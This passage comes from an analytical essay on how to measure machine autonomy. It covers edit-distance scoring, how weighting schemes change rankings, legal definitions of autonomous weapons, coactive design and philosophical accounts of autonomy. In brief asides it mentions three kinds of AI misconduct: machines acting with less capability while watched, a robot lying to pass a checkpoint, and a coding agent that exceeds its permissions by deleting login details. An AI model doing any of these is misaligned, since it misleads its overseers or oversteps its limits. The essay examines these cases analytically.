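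Pittman's own measure is for an observer who comes across an unfamiliar machine and doesn't know its code, its goals or how often a person helps it. This could matter to a soldier facing an unknown drone. The observer needs a table of the actions a person would take in the same situation, and sensors to record what the machine does. The score is the edit distance between the two sequences:

level of autonomy = edit distance (human actions, observed actions)

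An edit distance is usually the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose a person would drive left, straight, straight, right, and the machine drives left, straight, right, straight. Changing the last two actions makes the sequences match, so the distance is 2. Pittman maps scores below 2 to level 1, scores from 2.0 to 2.9 to level 2, and so on up to level 5. He treats the result as a minimum because a machine may be capable of more than it does while someone is watching.

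The score rises as a system's behaviour differs more from a human's, which seems wrong for a measure of replacement. A self-driving car that drove exactly like a careful person would be at level 1, even though it had completely replaced the driver. A remotely controlled car with a drunk operator could easily score higher.

The method also leaves out any action that isn't in the human table, so it would exclude some of the best evidence that a machine had produced a new option. An ordinary edit distance tends to grow with the length of the recording, so an hour of driving could produce a distance in the hundreds. Pittman doesn't explain how to convert that to a range that ends at 5.9.

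Pittman presents the measure as theoretical and hasn't tested it on any machine. He acknowledges that it needs good sensors, that an adversary could mislead it, and that it works only where somebody has recorded what a person would do. He is addressing a real problem, since the other methods need information that an outsider rarely has. But an observer can't tell from a machine's movements alone whether a person is steering it.

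### How the weights pick the winner

Even with perfect measurements, somebody would still have to decide how to combine them. Suppose system A scores 9 for independence, 2 for adaptability and 1 for discretion, a profile a bit like the Tomahawk's. System B scores 4, 5 and 5. The table compares them under five rules for combining the scores.

| Rule | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
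| Average with equal weights | 4.0 | 4.7 | B |
| Average with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 6.0 | 4.4 | A |
| Lowest score | 1 | 4 | B |
| Highest score | 9 | 5 | A |
| Cube root of the three scores multiplied together | 2.6 | 4.6 | B |

With the second rule, for example, A gets

0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.0

and B gets

0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.4

A fairly small change of opinion about how much independence matters can change the winner. If independence has weight w and the other two scores share the rest equally, A gets 1.5 + 7.5w and B gets 5 − w. B wins when all three weights are equal, at about 0.33 each, and A wins once w exceeds about 0.41.

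Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 imply that one extra point of independence is worth three extra points of discretion. A warehouse owner might accept that, because her robots follow the same aisles every day without needing to improvise, and she saves money each time one runs without a supervisor. A rescue team searching a collapsed building would probably reject it, because a robot that can't cope with rubble is no use to them, however rarely it needs an operator. The team would do better to judge each robot by its lowest score.

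Neither buyer is mistaken, because how much independence matters depends on the job. Testing can show whether a robot's 9 for independence is accurate, but not which buyer has the right weights.

Sometimes the choice of weights doesn't change the ranking. If system B scored 9, 5 and 5, it would match A on independence and beat it on the other two, so any average that gave some weight to all three scores would put B ahead. Checking for this first can avoid an unnecessary argument about weights.

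### A profile or a total?

For most technical purposes, a profile of separate scores is better than a single total. An engineer who hears that a robot's total has fallen from 15 to 12 doesn't know whether to work on its sensors or its planner. A profile also lets engineers compare a machine with a particular job. Suppose a job requires 4 for mission complexity, 6 for environmental complexity and 5 for human independence, and a robot scores 7, 3 and 5. Both sets of scores total 15, but the robot falls three points short on the environment. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk rises with the gap on any axis. The robot's extra ability to handle complicated missions wouldn't help it operate in a snowstorm.

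A profile can also reveal a dangerous combination, such as high independence with a poor ability to identify targets. Marra and McNeil describe an air-defence system that shoots down incoming missiles automatically because they arrive too fast for people to react. It once locked on to an American helicopter over Baghdad and prepared to fire because it couldn't tell the helicopter from a missile.

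A low score for independence isn't always reassuring either. In 1988 the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes mistook a civilian airliner for an Iranian fighter jet. The crew could have vetoed the shot, but they let the system fire. Even if a regulator knew that the crew had a veto, they would still need to find out how well the system identified aircraft and whether the crew would challenge it.

People still have practical reasons to want a single number. In *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles*, Huang, Messina and Albus report on the working group's first meeting, in July 2003. Officials there wanted metrics for judging the autonomy that contractors offered to sell them. Some participants preferred to name a machine's modes of operation, because the steps between numbers might not be equal. Others replied that soldiers find numbers easier, and the group settled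 on a simple scale up to 10. It also wanted detailed specifications for engineers and testers, and short numerical ratings for commanders, programme managers and soldiers.

A buyer has to rank the bids, and may face a complaint from a losing company if it can't explain the ranking. A total with published weights can at least be checked. The buyer should fix the weights before seeing any bids, since the makers of A and B would each argue for weights that favour their own machine. It should also set a minimum for each score and use the total only to rank the machines that pass. A minimum of 3 on every score would exclude A, even under the weights that put it ahead.

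A regulator may also need a single threshold for deciding which machines to inspect. If it inspects every machine with an average score of at least 4.5, it will inspect System B, which averages 4.7, but not System A, which averages 4.0. Yet people would leave System A alone for long periods in conditions it can't handle. The regulator could keep the rule simple and still include System A by also inspecting any machine that scores above 7 for independence and below 5 for adaptability.

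## What would critics measure instead?

A regulator could avoid arguing about weights by replacing the score with a single yes-or-no question about each machine, an approach some lawyers prefer for weapons. Engineers who study teamwork between people and robots think that doing without people is the wrong thing to measure. Some philosophers think autonomy depends on whether a machine has goals or reasons of its own.

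### One question for a weapons treaty

Crootof thinks the engineers' approach is needlessly detailed for the law of armed conflict. It scores a weapon's independence, adaptability and assertiveness at each of the four stages of the OODA loop, which makes 12 scores per weapon. Even if each score could only be low, middle or high, there would be 3^12, or 531,441, possible profiles, and treaty drafters would have to agree on which ones to ban. She also worries that such a detailed treaty could treat two weapons differently for technical reasons, even though they operate similarly in practice.

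Under her own test, a weapon is autonomous if it can use lethal force against a specific target without an affirmative action by a person. Choosing not to use a veto doesn't count as an action, so her threshold for autonomy falls between levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan's scale, where the computer stops needing approval.

The test concerns what a weapon can do, however its owners use it. Crootof compares such weapons to the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner with one mode for cleaning a patch the owner picks and another in which it works out how to cover the whole room. The Roomba is autonomous even if its owner only ever uses the first mode. Likewise, the Aegis naval system is an autonomous weapon even on a ship whose crew approves every shot, because it has a mode that lets it fire by itself.

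The US Defense Department draws a similar line. Its 2023 policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in full in DefenseScoop, 2023). This expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2012 version said "human operator" and the new one says only "operator", but the new text still defines an operator as a person.

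The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff generally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials have to approve it again before the armed forces field it. A semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need this review.

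### A missile that finds its target after launch

Suppose an operator watching a drone's video sees a tank behind a hill and fires a missile at it. The missile can't detect the tank from the launcher. It flies over the hill, turns on its sensor and hits something that matches a tank. It isn't obvious whether the operator or the missile selected the target.

The 2012 directive called such a missile semi-autonomous if the operator's tactics and procedures maximized the chance that the sensor would pick up only the targets she had chosen. Mark Gubrud, a member of a group that campaigns for robot arms control, objected that the directive set no limit on how sophisticated the missile's sensors and software could be. Crootof quotes him calling this "a loophole The Terminator could walk through".

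Crootof would look at how specific the operator's choice of target was. A missile is semi-autonomous if the operator chose a particular target, such as one tank, and autonomous if the operator chose only a type of target. The Israeli Harpy counts as autonomous because the person who launches it knows what sort of radar it will attack but not which one.

The missile's flight time can affect how specific the operator's choice of target was. Suppose the chosen tank drives off at 30 kilometres an hour as soon as the missile leaves, and the missile searches everywhere the tank could have reached. After two minutes, the search area is a circle with a radius of one kilometre, covering about three square kilometres. After ten minutes, the radius is five kilometres and the area is about 79 square kilometres. If there is one other matching tank for every three square kilometres, the small circle contains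 about one other tank and the large one about 26. If the missile picks at random, its chance of hitting the chosen tank is roughly one in two after the short flight and one in 27 after the long one, even though the operator did exactly the same thing both times.

Read strictly, the capability rule would make this missile autonomous on every flight, even when its target is the only tank for miles, because it is always *able* to pick from a group. Judging each shot by how the operator used the missile would avoid that, but the missile would then change class from one shot to the next. Crootof herself rejects Sharkey's distinction between structured and open settings, partly because it would make a weapon's class depend on where it was deployed, and so make a ban impossible to enforce.

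Scharre and Horowitz proposed a third definition, based on whether the weapon's purpose is to engage targets that no person has specifically chosen. The missile would remain semi-autonomous as long as its makers meant operators to fire it at tanks they had chosen. Scharre has some stake in the argument because he led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. A definition based on purpose is easy to exploit, because a manufacturer can declare a modest purpose for a very capable weapon.

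The other difficult case is a weapon whose operator must approve each shot within seconds, such as C-RAM, a land-based gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. Crootof says it would be semi-autonomous if any affirmative act by the operator were enough to make it so, but her chart of weapons lists it as autonomous. She reasons that a person with no time to assess the target, its military significance and the likely harm to bystanders is only a rubber stamp.

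That seems right, given how often the paid testers approved a dangerous command from Claude Code. But then a yes-or-no answer depends on how much time is enough, which Crootof says will vary with the situation.

### What a yes or no leaves out

A single answer also puts very different machines in one class. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe three dimensions of autonomy that people often mix up:

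- the relationship of command between person and machine, including whether the person can intervene
- the complexity of the machine
- the type of decision it makes

Scharre and Horowitz treat how far a machine works without human help, how complex it is, and how much harm its decisions can do as independent dimensions. A toaster and a landmine are both simple devices that work without help once somebody has set them, but a landmine can do far more harm. A replacement measure mostly captures how far a machine works without human help. The option-set sub-test captures some of its complexity, but none of the four sub-tests captures how much harm a decision can do. Scharre and Horowitz also consider it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task.

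A naval gun and a Harpy both count as autonomous on Crootof's test, but that result isn't enough for the people who design or use them. The gun's designer needs to know how quickly a sailor can override it, and the officer who launches the Harpy needs to know how far it will search.

To apply the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, somebody has to record who supervises a weapon, what it attacks and where, details that a measure of human replacement leaves out. An autonomous weapon can skip the senior review if an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed ship against attacks such as a salvo of missiles, as long as it engages only objects, not people. A weapon that has already passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. The directive doesn't apply to mines, so it excludes the sea mines that release torpedoes, which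 Crootof counts as autonomous weapons.

Crootof acknowledges that autonomous weapons can have different degrees of autonomous capability, and that supervision may matter a great deal when deciding how to regulate them. Her test is for deciding which weapons a treaty covers, and a "yes" or "no" is better for that than 12 scores. Once a weapon is covered, its regulators will still want most of the scores.

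### Control before anyone pulls the trigger

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks a test that covers only weapons starts too late in the targeting process. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes software that finds and recommends targets, such as the Gospel, which Israel has used in Gaza. The American directive doesn't govern such software because it isn't a weapon. In a 2020 demonstration, one US system combined data from many sources, a second recognised threats and generated coordinates, and a third matched targets with weapons. None of these counts as a weapon system either. If a person then approves each strike, Crootof's test could classify the weapon as semi-autonomous even though software did nearly all the work before the approval.

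US planners expect software to do more of the work of targeting. A Bloomberg report, republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions, but it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about it, an official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

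DiNapoli wants officials to stop using the phrase "in the loop" because its meaning depends on what the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is "in the loop" if the loop includes steering, but "on the loop" if it covers only the car's speed and its distance from the car in front. The phrase also sets no standard for what the person does, so an operator who is asleep still counts as being in the loop.

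In place of the loop, he proposes "meaningful human control", which he says generally exists if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can exercise it by designing and testing the system, by operating it, or by supervising it. Less involvement in one requires more in another. A supervisor of a drone swarm, for instance, may not be able to follow each drone, but she can correct the swarm when she learns that some have strayed from the mission.

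His standard covers much more of the process than Crootof's, but it is harder to apply. He doesn't say how much testing makes up for how much lost supervision. Three of the four earlier definitions he compares require that people be able to intervene in an attack. He drops this requirement, so a thoroughly tested weapon that nobody could stop might still count as being under meaningful human control. He accepts the vagueness as a strength, like that of the "reasonable person" in negligence law. A court can work with such a standard because it has time to hear both sides, but a tester couldn't use it to score a weapon. Tan (July 2026) was still complaining in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

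### Should machines do without people at all?

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) argues that designers should build robots as interdependent teammates. A replacement measure lowers a robot's score each time its operator helps. Johnson and colleagues would first ask whether the help made the pair better at the job.

They distinguish hard from soft interdependence. Interdependence is hard when one party can't do something without the other. Hal has no arms, for example, so it needs a person to open a gate. Interdependence is soft when help is optional but useful. Hal may be able to judge whether the verge beside a boulder will bear its weight, but an operator who knows the road could warn it about a hidden ditch.

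Removing soft interdependence can make the work worse. Suppose Hal misses 20% of bad verges, and the operator also misses 20% when he looks through Hal's camera. If their mistakes are independent and either can stop Hal, they both miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. A Hal that never involves the operator scores higher for independence but drives onto five times as many bad verges. The benefit disappears if the operator trusts Hal whenever it reports firm ground, because together they then miss 20% again.

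Johnson and colleagues design for joint work by listing the parts of a job and recording who could do each part alone, who could do it only unreliably and who could help. They use the list to work out what the parties need to observe and predict about each other, and how they can direct each other. At the verge, the operator would need to see Hal's estimate of how firm the ground is, know where Hal is about to go and have a way to redirect it.

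The critics' experimental evidence is suggestive but limited. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had people work with a software agent to collect coloured blocks in a set order from rooms in a simulated building. The researchers varied how much the agent did by itself. A more autonomous agent left the person with less to do but was harder to follow, and the researchers concluded that more autonomy can eventually make a team perform worse if its designers neglect interdependence. This doesn't show that autonomy is harmful when the agent keeps its partner informed. In Schermerhorn and Scheutz's experiment, the robot took the initiative and explained its refusals, and its teams did better.

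They also tried coactive design in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2013. Twenty-six teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot that had to drive a vehicle, walk over rough ground and connect a hose. The team that used coactive design came first with 52 points, and the runner-up had 39. The teams also had different programmers and walking software, so nobody can say how much of the lead came from the design method.

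Working together has costs as well. Endsley and Kaber's students did worse when they shared the planning with the computer.

A person can also have a role in an automated process without making decisions. DiNapoli cites an article by Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price that lists nine roles for a human in such a process. These include slowing it down, giving reasons to the people it affects, taking over in an emergency and preserving somebody's job. Suppose a council's software decides every housing application correctly, and the council dismisses the clerk who used to explain the decisions. The software's replacement score doesn't change, because the clerk no longer decided anything, but the applicants have lost the person who explained decisions to them.

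### Who had the wheel?

The best defense of the replacement measure is that people still need to know who decided, however closely they work with their machines. On 21 August 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. DiNapoli describes how the crew was using the ship's touch-screen system in a mode that let other stations take over the steering unilaterally. Control moved by accident from the helm to another station, and the ship turned into the tanker's path while the confused crew tried to regain control.

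The crew and the steering system were thoroughly interdependent, which was part of the problem. Advocates of coactive design would say that the system wasn't observable enough, and they would probably be right. But they would recommend showing everybody on the bridge which station has control, and that is information about how decisions are divided.

The same information matters after an accident. The Navy first blamed the crew, while transport safety investigators found that the system's design had made operator errors more likely. In a simpler hypothetical case from DiNapoli, a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat and it kills a civilian. If several men in the area were wearing blue hats, the people who chose the description are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the people who developed and tested it may be. Describing the commander and the drone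 as a team wouldn't help anyone choose between these explanations.

Coactive design starts by recording who can do each part of the job, which is close to what a detailed replacement measure would provide. The critics' argument is strongest against people who treat a high replacement score as the goal. A designer can measure how often Hal calls its operator without trying to eliminate those calls.

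### Goals and reasons

Bradshaw, Johnson and their colleagues distinguish two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself and do its task without help. Self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. These roughly correspond to capability and authority, and each combination of the two has its own risk.

| | Free from outside control | Under close outside control |
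|---|---|---|
| **Able to do the task alone** | People can't tell what the machine is doing | The machine's ability goes to waste |
| **Unable to do the task alone** | People trust the machine with work it will get wrong | People have to do most of the work |

A blind Hal crossing a quarry unsupervised belongs in the bottom left of the chart. It is self-directed only in that nobody is controlling it, and somebody else chose its destination.

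In *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, Simmler and Frischknecht (2021) grade automation and technical autonomy separately, each on five levels. They define automation as how much of the work a machine does, whether or not it follows a fixed procedure. Technical autonomy concerns the machine's inner workings, including how far people can trace its results and whether it adapts by learning. A computer that calculates every parking fine from a fixed table, with no staff involved, is highly automated but has little technical autonomy. Automation is low when a learning system only suggests diagnoses to a doctor who makes every decision, even though the system's technical autonomy is high.

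Critics would call a replacement measure mostly a measure of automation. The dispute is partly about words, but the critics do point to a difference that a low intervention rate can't reveal. The parking computer and a learning system that set fines by itself could both run for a year without human intervention, yet only the learning system might start to treat some drivers differently for reasons nobody could trace.

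Some philosophers think neither kind of score measures autonomy. Wheeler (2020), in *Autonomy*, focuses on whether a system's goals are its own. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, follow Kant in tying autonomy to acting for reasons. They argue that an autonomous agent's reasons must be coherent, which rules out reasons that would defeat themselves if everyone acted on them. Suppose a delivery robot lies about a parcel's contents to get through a checkpoint faster. If every robot in a hurry lied, the guards would stop believing them and the lie would no longer work, so the robot's reason is not coherent.

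A machine could replace every operator and still fail these standards. A town might leave its waterworks to a machine for 30 years. The machine devises new ways to treat the river water, keeps the supply running through floods and droughts, and changes its plans without calling anyone. It would get the top score on all four sub-tests. But its only goal is the one its designers gave it, to supply safe water as cheaply as possible. It can't consider whether cheap water is worth the damage to the river's fish, and its only reason for preferring cheap water is that somebody built it that way.

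Suppose the next town has a machine that can reflect on its goals and defend them with coherent reasons. It concludes that the residents should have a say in how it treats their water, so it calls an engineer 40 times a day to ask her to approve every change. This machine might meet the philosophers' criteria for autonomy, but it would score poorly on a replacement measure.

Testing whether a machine has goals of its own is much harder than counting phone calls. People get their first desires from biology and upbringing, so a machine's goal can be its own even if it came from outside. Presumably the machine must be able to examine the goal and revise it. But a waterworks that started protecting fish might have revised its goals or might have a software fault, and its behaviour alone wouldn't settle which. An agent exceeding its permissions isn't good evidence of its own goals either, because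 a coding agent that deletes somebody's login details may just be overzealous in carrying out the user's request to tidy up.

A philosophical standard would also work badly in a weapons treaty. If autonomous machines are ethical by definition, as Hooker and Kim's title suggests, a ban on autonomous weapons would cover only ethical ones. The British defence ministry came close to a similar problem in 2011, when it described autonomous systems as self-aware and able to understand higher-level intent. Crootof points out that under this definition, a weapon that selected and attacked targets by itself would count as "automated" rather than autonomous if it lacked human-level understanding. Britain's policy against using autonomous weapons therefore ruled out very little.

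The replacement measure is meant only to describe how people and machines divide up decisions, so it doesn't conflict with Wheeler or with Hooker and Kim. It can't establish whether either waterworks deserves praise, blame or a say in its own future, but it does show that the first town can manage without an engineer on call, while the second needs someone to answer the phone 40 times a day.
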